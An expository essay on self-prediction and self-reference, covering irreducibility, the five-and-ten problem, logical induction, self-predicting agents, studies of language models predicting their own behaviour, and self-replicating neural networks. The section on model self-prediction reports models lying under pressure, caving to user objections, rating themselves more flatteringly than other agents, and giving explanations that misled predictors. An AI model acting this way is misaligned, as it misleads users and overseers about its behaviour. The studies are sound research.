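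Diagonal arguments don't show whether a particular process has a short cut. Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its result without going through essentially every step, and he suspected that human decision-making is such a process. He gave examples but no exact definition. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye later proposed one, under which a function $f$ is irreducible if every efficient machine that computes $f(n)$ essentially also has to compute $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and so on up to $f(n-1)$. Krumm and Müller note that it isn't clear how many functions meet this definition, or whether it is the right one for questions about agents.

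### A faster predictor outside the program

$D$ can contradict $P$ only because it has enough time to run $P$. Another agent with slightly more computing power doesn't face this obstacle. As Aaronson puts it, arguments about self-reference can't stop one agent from predicting another.

Suppose that $D$ takes a million steps and that Alice simulates it with the tenfold overhead, so she needs ten million steps. If her computer is 100 times faster than the one that runs $D$, she has the result when $D$ has finished only a tenth of its run. $D$ can't contradict her, because it would have to run her ten-million-step simulation within its own million steps. Giving $D$ a later deadline doesn't change this, because it also lengthens the run that Alice simulates.

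Alice has to keep her prediction from $D$. If a program takes the announced prediction as input and outputs the opposite, neither 0 nor 1 is a correct announcement. Donald MacKay made this point about human choices in 1960, and Lloyd builds on it. But Alice can still prove afterwards that she was right, either by sealing her prediction in an envelope for Bob to open later or by sending it to him encrypted and giving him the key after he has acted. Aaronson suspects that if she could do this reliably, Bob's view of himself would change as much as if he had known the predictions in advance.

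Lloyd imagines a computer that simulates a person's brain faster than real time and presents the finished decision, and he expects the person to find this demoralising. Lloyd and Aaronson disagree about how much weight to give the limits on self-prediction. Aaronson thinks that prediction by others threatens free will more than self-prediction does, so he sets computational obstacles aside and asks whether the laws of physics would let Alice gather enough information about Bob's brain without destroying it. She would not have this difficulty with a program whose code and input she could read.

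### Whether the timing matters

Krumm and Müller accept that Lloyd's reasoning explains why agents seem free, but object that it doesn't bear on whether they are free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord had already made the same objection to Wolfram. In *Free Agency and Determinism* (2023), Krumm and Müller also summarise Lloyd's result as showing that predicting an agent "typically" takes longer than the agent's own decision, which is more than he proved.

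Their main argument is a thought experiment about John, a cook who chooses his breakfast from thousands of dishes. On some mornings he thinks of his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Scientists scan John and his flat in the evening, lock the data and a powerful computer in a safe, and let the computer simulate the night and morning. If the simulation ends before breakfast, they can tell John what he is about to cook. If it ends later, they can open the safe in front of him and show him that the result matches what he cooked.

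In either case, the scientists might claim that John's feelings that morning made no difference, because the evening's data already determined the dish. Krumm and Müller argue that the truth of this claim depends on whether the simulation had to contain something that corresponds to John's thoughts about his wife, not on when the computer finishes. If every successful simulation must contain this, they would call John the source of his decision, a property they name computational sourcehood.

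This is a fair point about free will, but Lloyd mainly claimed to explain the impression of freedom, and he left readers to decide whether his result defends free will or explains an illusion. Timing does matter for self-prediction, because a statement made after the decision is not a prediction.

Krumm and Müller conjecture that universal machines have to simulate most other machines step by step. The universal machines in textbooks do this, and the simulated machine's complete state appears on their tapes at regular intervals. The conjecture can't be extended to all machines, because the slow prime-number machine is a counterexample. It has also proved difficult to define what it means for a universal machine to contain the states of the machine it simulates.

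Requiring only that some simple procedure can extract those states is too weak, because a machine that only makes one mark per step would then count as a simulation of every other machine. The extraction procedure could do the simulation itself by counting the marks and running the other machine for that many steps, in time proportional to the number of marks.

On the other hand, a universal machine can run every step of a simulation while keeping the simulated tape encrypted, apart from the squares it is working on. If the key takes exponentially long to compute, no simple procedure can recover the states, even though the simulation takes place. Krumm and Müller therefore propose that similar states of the simulated machine should correspond to similar states of the universal machine. They haven't found a satisfactory definition of "similar", and their 2023 paper leaves the problem open.

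Even if the conjecture is true, a simulation that goes through every step of John's decision can finish before he decides if it runs on a machine faster than his brain.

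## Predicting oneself without running oneself

A program that does slow, unnecessary work, like the prime-number machine, could get its own code and use it to work out its output long before that work would finish. The diagonal argument rules out a short cut that works for every program, but an agent that wants to predict itself needs only one that works for its own code. It could try to prove facts about its output, or learn from experience what it tends to do. Language models don't receive their own weights as input, but researchers have measured how well the models predict their own behavior.

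### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that cares only about money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. They show how it can take the $5 even though it reasons correctly about its own code.

The agent $A$ and its universe $U$ are programs that contain each other's code by the quine construction. $U$ outputs the amount of money the agent ends up with.

```
A: search for a proof of a sentence of the form
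     "if A outputs 5 then U outputs x, and
      if A outputs 10 then U outputs y"
   if the search finds one with x > y, output 5
   otherwise output 10

U: output whatever A outputs
```

Here $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10, and the search stops after a fixed time. One would expect the search to find nothing with $x > y$, because the \$10 bill is worth more, so $A$ should output 10.

Let $P$ be the sentence "if $A$ outputs 5 then $U$ outputs 5, and if $A$ outputs 10 then $U$ outputs 0". Suppose $P$ has a proof.

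| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| $A$'s search finds a proof with $x > y$, so $A$ outputs 5 | $A$'s code |
| $U$ outputs 5, so the first half of $P$ is true | $U$'s code |
| The second half of $P$ is true too | $A$ doesn't output 10, and an implication with a false first part is true |

So if $P$ is provable, it is true. The theory in which $A$ searches can carry out this argument, so it proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$. By Löb's theorem, it proves $P$. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

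The proof is correct. The sentence "if $A$ outputs 10 then $U$ outputs 0" is true in the logician's sense because $A$ doesn't output 10. The sentence "if $A$ outputs 10 then $U$ outputs 10" is true for the same reason, and it also follows directly from $U$'s code. The agent goes wrong by treating the first sentence as a forecast of what would happen if it took the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious.

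A longer proof search makes the agent choose worse. With a short search, it finds no proof of $P$ and takes the $10 by default. With a long enough search, it always takes the $5, by the same kind of reasoning that makes two FairBots with a large proof limit cooperate. Searching even longer doesn't correct the error, because the agent's choice makes $P$ true.

Without access to its own code, the agent couldn't prove that a proof of $P$ would lead it to output 5. The code even lets the agent predict its action before it acts, because $P$ and $U$'s code together imply that $A$ doesn't output 10. But the prediction comes true only because the agent acts on it, and the agent ends up with $5 less than if it had output 10.

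### Repairs and their limits

**Searching for short proofs first.** The program above treats the two actions differently, taking the $5 if it finds a certain kind of proof and the $10 otherwise. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what each action leads to, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better action. This agent takes the $10, because $U$ is so simple that the correct sentence has a very short proof. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to analyse. If a programmer replaces $U$ with a complicated program that behaves the same way, the shortest proof may be the spurious one.

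**Uncertainty about the hardware.** An agent that knows its code perfectly may still be unsure whether its computer will run the code correctly. It can then give every action a nonzero probability. Agents that reason with probabilities normally evaluate an action $a$ by the probability of a good outcome given $a$, and a nonzero probability for $a$ prevents this from being 0 divided by 0, as it would be if the agent were certain that it won't do $a$.

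However, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. The probabilities may also mislead the agent even when they are well defined. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Since a damaged agent would do many other harmful things, the agent concludes that going right is bad. If it therefore always goes left, it learns nothing about the path on the right.

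An agent can occasionally act at random, so that every action has some small probability of being taken. This strategy is called epsilon-exploration. If the agent faces similar choices often enough, it learns what each action leads to. It must not be able to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the others. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest a rule that an agent does something else when it becomes too certain of its next action.

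The rule has a version for proofs. Before its usual search, the agent looks for a proof that it won't take the $10, and takes the $10 if it finds one. It does the same for the $5. If the theory proves only true sentences, neither search succeeds, because the agent would make any such proof's conclusion false by taking the money. Adding a few lines about $U$'s code to a proof of $P$ would turn it into a proof that $A$ doesn't output 10. So if the search about the $10 allows slightly longer proofs than the usual search, the usual search can't find a proof of $P$, and the agent takes the $10. The agent makes the right choice because it can no longer prove in advance what it will do.

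Exploration can also mislead an agent, because an action taken unpredictably may have different results from the same action when others can predict it. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Stealing once in a rare random experiment might benefit the agent, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might forgive a single theft. But an agent with a policy of stealing won't get the job.

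People have no trouble choosing the $10 bill. If they know they will take it, they may have absurd ideas about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", but those ideas still favour the $10. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to take the wrong bill often. They use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of "what would happen if I did something else" for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

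### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

A standard Bayesian reasoner gives probability 1 to everything that follows logically from what it knows. If it knows its own code, it knows what it will do, however long the code takes to run. No real program can reason like this. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable reasoner whose probabilities for logical and mathematical statements improve the longer it runs.

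"Logical Induction" models a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. On day $n$, a share in the sentence $\varphi$ costs $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ dollars and pays one dollar if $\varphi$ is true. A slow and reliable process proves more theorems every day. Traders are programs that decide, in time polynomial in $n$, what to buy and sell at the day's prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded and its possible gains are unbounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits its market.

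One can compute such prices by finding, each day, prices at which a combination of many traders can make almost no profit. Such prices exist by a fixed-point theorem similar to Kakutani's, because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices.

To have beliefs about itself, the reasoner needs sentences about its own prices, and writing them requires its code. A program computes the prices, so a sentence such as "$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ is between 0.6 and 0.8" is a statement of arithmetic about that program's output. Checking it directly still means recomputing the prices for day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove four results about such sentences. Each holds in the limit, for sequences of sentences $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \ldots$ that a program can write down quickly.

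**A logical inductor has approximately accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs.** If the price of $\varphi_n$ on day $n$ is clearly between 0.6 and 0.8, then the same-day price of the sentence "$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ is between 0.6 and 0.8" gets close to 1 as $n$ grows. If the price of $\varphi_n$ is clearly outside that range, the price of the sentence gets close to 0. The margin that counts as "clearly" can shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

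This is because a trader could profit from errors. Suppose the market kept pricing true sentences of this kind at 0.9 or less. A trader could tell from the price of $\varphi_n$ that the sentence is true, and buy it. The slow process eventually confirms the sentence, because it concerns a computation that ends, and the trader gains at least 10 cents per share. By repeating this, the trader would make an unlimited profit.

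**A logical inductor can handle paradoxical sentences.** For each day $n$, let $\chi_n$ be a sentence equivalent to $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n) < 0.3$. The price $\mathbb{P}_n(\chi_n)$ converges to 0.3 as $n$ grows. If it were 0.2 on infinitely many days, $\chi_n$ would be true on each of them, and a trader who bought it would gain 80 cents per share. If it were 0.4 on infinitely many days, $\chi_n$ would be false on each of them, and a trader who sold it would gain 40 cents per share. Christiano and his colleagues got the same value for the corresponding sentence in their probabilistic logic, but no program can compute their probabilities.

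**The reasoner doesn't expect to change its mind in a particular direction.** Today's price of a sentence approximately equals the price the reasoner expects it to have on a given later day. If the reasoner expected the price to rise from 0.5 to 0.7, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

**A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs.** Roughly, if it assumes that its price for a sentence will be above 0.9 on some later day, it now gives the sentence a probability of at least about 0.9. The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that acts only on proofs in a fixed theory from having this kind of trust. A logical inductor can have it because the trust is approximate and concerns probabilities.

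A logical inductor can also predict the outputs of slow programs before they finish, including programs that compute its own later output. If the outputs follow a pattern that a fast trader could detect, the inductor's prices come to reflect that pattern without waiting for the programs to finish. If the outputs look random to every fast trader and a tenth of them are 1, the price for "the output is 1" approaches 0.1. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, because the inductor can still mispredict any particular output.

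The results give no useful bound on how many days the reasoner needs before its beliefs are good, and the known algorithm is far too slow to run. Predicting one's own actions well also doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, which is about actions the agent doesn't take.

### Agents that learn to predict their own actions

An agent can also learn about its own behaviour the way it learns about anything else. Much of the work on this idea starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers all computable environments, favouring those with short descriptions as Solomonoff induction does, and chooses its actions by planning through every possible future. It predicts its environment but not itself, because the theory puts the agent outside the world it acts on.

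Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced an agent called Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. It replaces most of the planning with self-prediction. From its past actions, the agent learns a prediction $\zeta$ of what it will do in any situation, and it also learns a prediction $\xi$ of how the environment will respond. After a history $h$ it chooses

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a'),$$

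where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a')$ is the total reward it expects if it takes action $a'$ now and afterwards behaves as it predicts it will. A chess player would do something similar by considering each legal move and asking how well they usually play from the resulting position. Because the agent always picks the best next move, it plays a little better than it predicted, and these better moves become data for the next prediction. Under certain assumptions, its behaviour becomes as good as AIXI's.

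Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, remove the boundary between agent and environment. Each of their agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent itself, its surroundings and any other agents behave, and how they learn. The agent predicts its next action and its next observation with the same model.

The main condition is called the grain of truth. The agent's hypotheses must include the true universe, with some probability above zero. This gives a guarantee that its predictions will become accurate, and the reason is simple. Let the agent give each hypothesis $\nu$ the initial weight $w(\nu)$, and predict with the weighted average $\xi$. If $\mu$ is the true universe, the inequality from Solomonoff induction has the same form here. For every history $h$,

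$$\xi(h) \;\geq\; w(\mu)\,\mu(h).$$

The total expected prediction error over all time, measured in logarithmic units, is therefore at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. If the true universe starts with a weight of one in a thousand, the total is at most 6.9, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Meulemans and colleagues stress that this holds even if the future doesn't resemble the past, as when other agents are still learning.

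The condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe contains the agent. The agent's actions depend on $\xi$, so the true universe is at least as hard to compute as those actions. If the hypotheses are all the computable universes, $\xi$ isn't computable, and the true universe may not be among the hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with reflective oracles, which let the average $\xi$ belong to the class it averages over. Since no program can compute a reflective oracle, no program can be the ideal agent.

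With two or more agents, the failure can be more direct. Demski and Garrabrant point out that two rock-paper-scissors players who each try to win, and can each predict the other better than chance, are in the situation of the liar paradox.

Self-prediction changes what such an agent does in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Its choice is evidence about the copy's choice, because both run the same program. If it expects the copy to match it, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, so it cooperates. CliqueBot also cooperates with its copy, but it has to compare its source code with the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues' agent needs only the belief that similar agents behave similarly. Its preference for short descriptions supports that belief, because a universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs.

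Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy of oneself in the prisoner's dilemma. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that the agent would be happiest to learn it had taken, which here is cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's.

The guarantee covers only what actually happens. If the agent never takes some action, it gets no data about the consequences, and its beliefs about them can stay wrong forever. Meulemans and colleagues therefore prove that their agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs. This allows a milder form of the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent avoids a good action because of a false belief it never tests.

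None of these agents uses its own code. An agent that did could discard every universe in which it runs a different program, so it would have less to learn. But it would still have to find out what its program does, and it couldn't work out from the code alone which of the programs in the universe it is.

### Whether a language model predicts itself better than another model does

A language model consists of a short program and its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. It uses the weights to compute each token (a word or piece of a word) but can't read them as data. Even at one token per weight, 70 billion weights would fill a context of one million tokens 70,000 times. Still, the model that answers a question about its behaviour also produces that behaviour, which may give it an advantage over an outsider.

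*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2025) tested this by asking models about hypothetical prompts. For example, a model might be asked what the second character of its answer would be if it were prompted to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji". If the model answers "Togo" when actually given that prompt, the correct prediction is "o". The models had to make their predictions without writing out any reasoning first.

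Before training for this task, most models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model, or trained it further, on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, then tested both on six kinds of task that neither had trained on.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
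|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama 70B levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The much weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points.

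In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change its behaviour, but gave it no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have predicted its old behaviour.

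Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Given the words "Near the summits of Mount", the early layers of the network might arrive at "Fuji", and later layers might extract its second letter, "u". This would be a partial self-simulation inside a single pass through the network. It can work only if the model reaches its answer early enough to leave layers for the second step.

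A long output takes many passes, at least one for each word, while an immediate prediction has only one. This is consistent with the models' failure to predict, for example, the name of the main character in a story they would write. The training also didn't consistently help on less similar tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Tests that find little or no advantage

Users and developers mostly want to know how a model tends to behave, and they learn little about that from the second letter of a reply. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine evaluations to measure how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, or lying under pressure. They then asked the models to predict these rates for each type of situation. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning.

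The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and the measured rates when the models saw the exact test questions.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself | +0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general" | +0.28 |
| The average of other models' answers about themselves | +0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour, without asking any model | +0.53 |

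With only a description of the situation, the correlation for a model's answer about itself was +0.04. The models' answers fitted their own behaviour only slightly better than that of other models (+0.27 versus +0.25). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe AI assistants in general. The only reliable effect of mentioning the model itself was to make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the models' estimates for themselves were 0.15 lower than for a generic agent.

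The result is less informative for some evaluations than for others. On knowledge questions, the models mostly do worse on the same subjects, so there is hardly anything specific to each model to predict. In some tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, nearly all the predictable variation was specific to the model, and the models still predicted it poorly.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, trained models to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change their own behaviour. For example, Google's model Gemma misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the parameters were called `a` and `b`. The researchers collected thousands of such cases for several models. The training worked, and it carried over to kinds of prompt it hadn't covered.

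However, the models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 23,944 examples about one of the two, then did the same for the other. In both cases, the model trained on examples about the other predicted as well as the model trained on examples about itself. A stronger model that read only the conversation did about as well.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can report their temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model's next word is chosen. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They almost always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They judged their own temperature no better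 than other models judged it, and no better than chance. This is a weak test of Binder and colleagues' claim, because the temperature is a setting of the program that picks words from the network's output, and the network doesn't receive it as input.

### Why the results disagree

The tests differ in what the model must predict. While a model answers a question about a single short reply, it can carry out part of the computation that would produce that reply, but no single pass through the network produces a rate across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this is why fine-tuning can teach models to predict single replies but seems only to give them a list of facts about their rates.

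Studies of self-prediction differ in which outsiders they compare the model with. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report that even without fine-tuning, models predict themselves better than other models predict them ($p = 0.021$, on 796 test items). But those other models had no examples of the target model's behaviour, so they were easier to beat than the ones Binder and colleagues trained. Blandfort and Pawar used a harder comparison, the average behaviour of other models, which is already a good guide to what any one model will do.

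Similarity may explain part of a model's advantage at predicting itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models simply predict similar models better, and that no model is more similar to a given model than itself. Results in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) fit this. Li, Guo and colleagues trained several models to describe what patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B respond to, giving them the relevant internal numbers as input. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own patterns, and the unrelated Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. But the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, so the advantage was not limited to the model itself.

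**The papers cite different parts of Binder and colleagues' work.** Song and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger, fine-tuned models have special access to themselves. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree, but add that a model could get the same result by running its ordinary computation, without representing its own states as such. Karvonen and colleagues cite it for finding *no* special access in tests of whether a hint in the prompt influenced the answer. These readings are compatible because the main experiment found an advantage for short replies, while a separate test found that the models couldn't detect when an opinion in the prompt had biased their answers.

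The results on hints conflict, however. Karvonen and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found an advantage there with the same two models that showed none in Karvonen's experiment. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned the general habits of the model it predicts, which takes more data when the questions are more varied. Nobody has yet tested the second explanation by greatly increasing the data.

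**Explanations may reveal more than predictions.** Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted what each one would decide in a similar case. With the explanations, the predicting models avoided 11% to 37% of the errors they made without them. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had made the same decision, even stronger models.

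Still, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it follows a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men.

### Training changes the model it describes

Training a model to predict itself changes it slightly, so it no longer exactly matches the model that supplied the examples. Binder and colleagues allowed for this by fine-tuning the outside model on the behaviour of the already fine-tuned model. Blandfort and Pawar found the same problem, which they call a fixed-point problem, when they fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. Training would have to produce a model whose statements about itself match the model after training, including any changes the training caused. The recursion theorem guarantees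 such a match for programs that compute their own text, but ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to match records of its past behaviour.

*Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model's explanations followed its changing behaviour as long as the training examples were mostly right about the current model. The paper recomputed the examples at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with what Qwen3-8B would do at that moment. When the share was 70% or more, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or less, they matched neither well.

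The alternative is to keep the behaviour from changing. Karvonen and colleagues penalised any difference between the fine-tuned model's ordinary replies and the original model's, and the replies stayed almost the same. The model's predictions about itself didn't improve, which is what one would expect if it was using only what any outsider could learn from the same examples.

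## Neural networks that output, read or change their own weights

Any neural network, including a language model, consists of a short program and its weights. The program multiplies and adds in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. The program and weights together determine everything the network computes, so they are its source code, and the weights make up almost all of it.

A program that contains a network can be a quine like any other. This one stores two weights:

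```
W = [0.5, -1.25]
s = 'W = %r\ns = %r\nprint(s %% (W, s))'
print(s % (W, s))
```

The program outputs its own text, including the weights. The weights appear only once because `%r` can quote a list as well as a string. A programmer could make the program run the network too by adding the necessary lines to both the string and the instructions.

But here the surrounding program outputs the weights, not the network. Getting the network itself to calculate them is harder, because an ordinary network only multiplies numbers by its weights and doesn't treat the weights themselves as data.

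### One weight at a time

A network also cannot output all its weights at once if its last layer is fully connected and has more than one input. A layer with $A$ inputs and $B$ outputs has a weight for each pair, so it has $AB$ weights, or $A$ times as many weights as outputs. For example, a layer with 100 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 100,000 weights, and each additional output adds another 100.

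Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, avoided this by training a network to output one weight at a time. The network takes a weight's position as input and outputs that weight's value, so running it once for every position gives all the weights.

The network receives a weight's position as a list of numbers with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. A single number such as 5,017 would not work well, because a network's output changes only gradually with its input, while neighbouring weights can be very different.

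However, the list brings back the size problem at the network's input. Chang and Lipson's network has 20,100 weights, so the list has 20,100 entries, and connecting each entry to 100 units takes about two million more numbers. They chose these numbers at random and never trained them, so the network doesn't have to output them. The network therefore copies only about 1% of the numbers used in its calculation. A short program could regenerate the random numbers from a seed, but the network doesn't output that program either.

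### Training a network to copy itself

The training minimises the sum of the squared differences between the weights and the network's outputs for them. Unlike in ordinary training, every change to the weights also changes the target outputs. Chang and Lipson updated these targets once per pass through all the positions.

They got the best result by alternating ordinary training with a step they call regeneration, which replaces all the network's weights with the values it outputs for them. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error per weight.

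| Stage | Total squared error | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| After 100 passes of gradient descent | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| After ten rounds of regeneration and gradient descent | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

They also tried making random changes and keeping those that helped. This took about 5,000 passes to match what simple gradient descent achieved in ten.

A network whose weights are all zero outputs zero for every position, so it copies itself perfectly, just as the empty program does by outputting nothing. Regeneration without gradient descent quickly led to this network. When the two were combined, the weights kept a normal size, so the low error in the last row isn't just the result of shrinking them.

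Even the best network isn't a strict quine, because its output doesn't exactly match its weights. Chang and Lipson reply that copying in nature is imperfect too. That is a reasonable defence if the copies can still copy themselves, but a single low error doesn't show that they can.

Chang and Lipson then trained a network to copy itself and recognise handwritten digits. It classified 90.41% of the test images correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only to recognise digits. As training continued, the network got better at recognising digits and worse at copying itself. The total error, which training was supposed to reduce, fell at first and then rose.

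Chang and Lipson compare this with the trade-off between survival and reproduction in animals. A simpler explanation may be that each training step uses the current weights as the correct answers, but learning about digits changes the weights and makes those answers out of date.

The trade-off between self-replication and a second task may not be general. Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2021), in *Goals for self-replicating neural networks*, found that a second task can complement self-replication and even stabilise it. Their tasks were basic arithmetic, which leaves a network much more capacity to copy itself than image recognition does.

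### Errors over generations

*Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators* (Illium, Zorn and colleagues, 2022) uses a design that makes copying easier. Its small networks receive the current value of a weight, along with three numbers for its position, and output a new value. A network doesn't need to store its weights in some other form, because it can copy each value from input to output, as von Neumann's copier did with the symbols on the tape.

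They call a network an $\varepsilon$-fixpoint if every output is within $\varepsilon$ of the weight it should reproduce. Such a network approximately reproduces its own weights, so it is closer to a quine than to Rogers' fixed points, where only the behaviour has to match.

A network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why small errors matter. It ignores the position and multiplies the value by $a$ and then by $b$, so its output is $ab$ times its input. When applied to its own weights, it turns $a$ into $ab \cdot a$ and $b$ into $ab \cdot b$, so the product $p = ab$ becomes $p^3$.

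| Product $p$ | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | about 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 512 |

Only $p = 1$ gives a useful copier, and any deviation from 1 grows, so a network that copies itself almost perfectly can still have useless descendants. If $p$ is 1.0000001, the deviation roughly triples in each generation, and after 13 generations the product is about 17% too high.

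The larger networks behave similarly. According to Illium and colleagues, repeatedly applying a random network to itself drives its weights to zero or infinity, but training the network on its own weights usually gives a non-trivial fixed point with an $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-7}$ or less.

*Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chang and Lipson's networks could no longer reproduce after some generations and lost their ability to do the second task. It also describes a remedy from 2021, in which Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev trained a network so that a parent with slightly wrong weights still produces a child close to the original. In terms of the example, each generation then has to shrink a deviation instead of tripling it. Copying some of the weights exactly made this possible.

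Illium and colleagues also built larger networks in which a small self-replicating network replaces each weight. Its task is to multiply its input by a fixed number, as a weight does. When the larger network learned to add two numbers, all the small networks could both copy themselves and do their part of the sum. When it learned to recognise digits, some small networks specialised in copying and others in the task. Removing those that specialised in copying barely affected the larger network's accuracy.

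### Networks that generate their successors

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Pedersen and colleagues designed hypernetworks that also generate changes to copies of themselves. An outer program runs the evolution, and one generation works as follows:

1. The outer program copies the weights of a parent exactly.
2. The parent takes a description of its own architecture as input and generates a set of random changes.
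3. The outer program adds these changes to the copy, which becomes the child.
4. Parents and children each generate the weights of a small control network, which then attempts a task.
5. The hypernetworks whose control networks score highest become the next parents.

The parent's weights determine how much each part of the child changes. The child inherits a mutated copy of these weights, so the mutation rate evolves too. The outer program always adds a little extra noise, so a lineage that has reduced its own mutations to zero can recover.

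The hypernetwork has to output changes for all its adjustable weights, which raises the size problem again. Pedersen and colleagues solved it the way Chang and Lipson did, with a layer of fixed random numbers. Because step 1 is exact, a child differs from its parent only by the changes in steps 2 and 3, and copying errors don't build up.

They tested the method on a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. After 600 generations they reversed the controls, so that the command for left moved the cart right, and after 1,000 generations they restored them. In all ten runs, the best hypernetworks got perfect scores again after both changes, usually within a few generations. None of the five other evolutionary algorithms recovered consistently. The random variation among the hypernetworks rose soon after each change, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

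The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-reference. The other algorithms evolved the control network's weights directly, and one of them used a mutation rate that decreased over time, which is a disadvantage when the task changes late in the run. The two algorithms that, like the hypernetworks, adapt their mutation rates are a fairer test, and they too did worse than the hypernetworks.

On the harder task of making a simulated four-legged robot walk, the hypernetworks scored above 2,000 points after 1,000 generations. The highest possible score is about 4,000, and standing still earns about 1,000. The method is also slow, because computing changes with a network takes much more computation than drawing them at random, and the hypernetwork has to grow quickly with the size of the control network.

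Only the weights evolve, including those that set the mutation rate. The architecture, the random layer, the copying, the extra noise and the selection of parents stay the same, although Pedersen and colleagues write that the networks evolve themselves.

### Who does the copying?

Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, objects that a neural network quine is not really a self-replicator because it depends on machinery it doesn't produce. Something else has to train the original network, list the weight positions, run the network on each one and put the outputs into a new network. The objection applies even more strongly to the 2025 hypernetworks, where an outer program copies the parent.

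Schmidgall's alternative is a program that reads its own text into memory and trains a network to generate that text character by character, using each output as the input for the next character. When the network succeeds, the program writes the generated text to a new file and runs it. The new program then trains a new network from scratch.

In a further experiment, each program produced two offspring with random changes to settings such as the learning rate and the size of the network. At most 16 programs could run at once, so programs that trained their networks faster had an advantage. Across 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 to 41 seconds.

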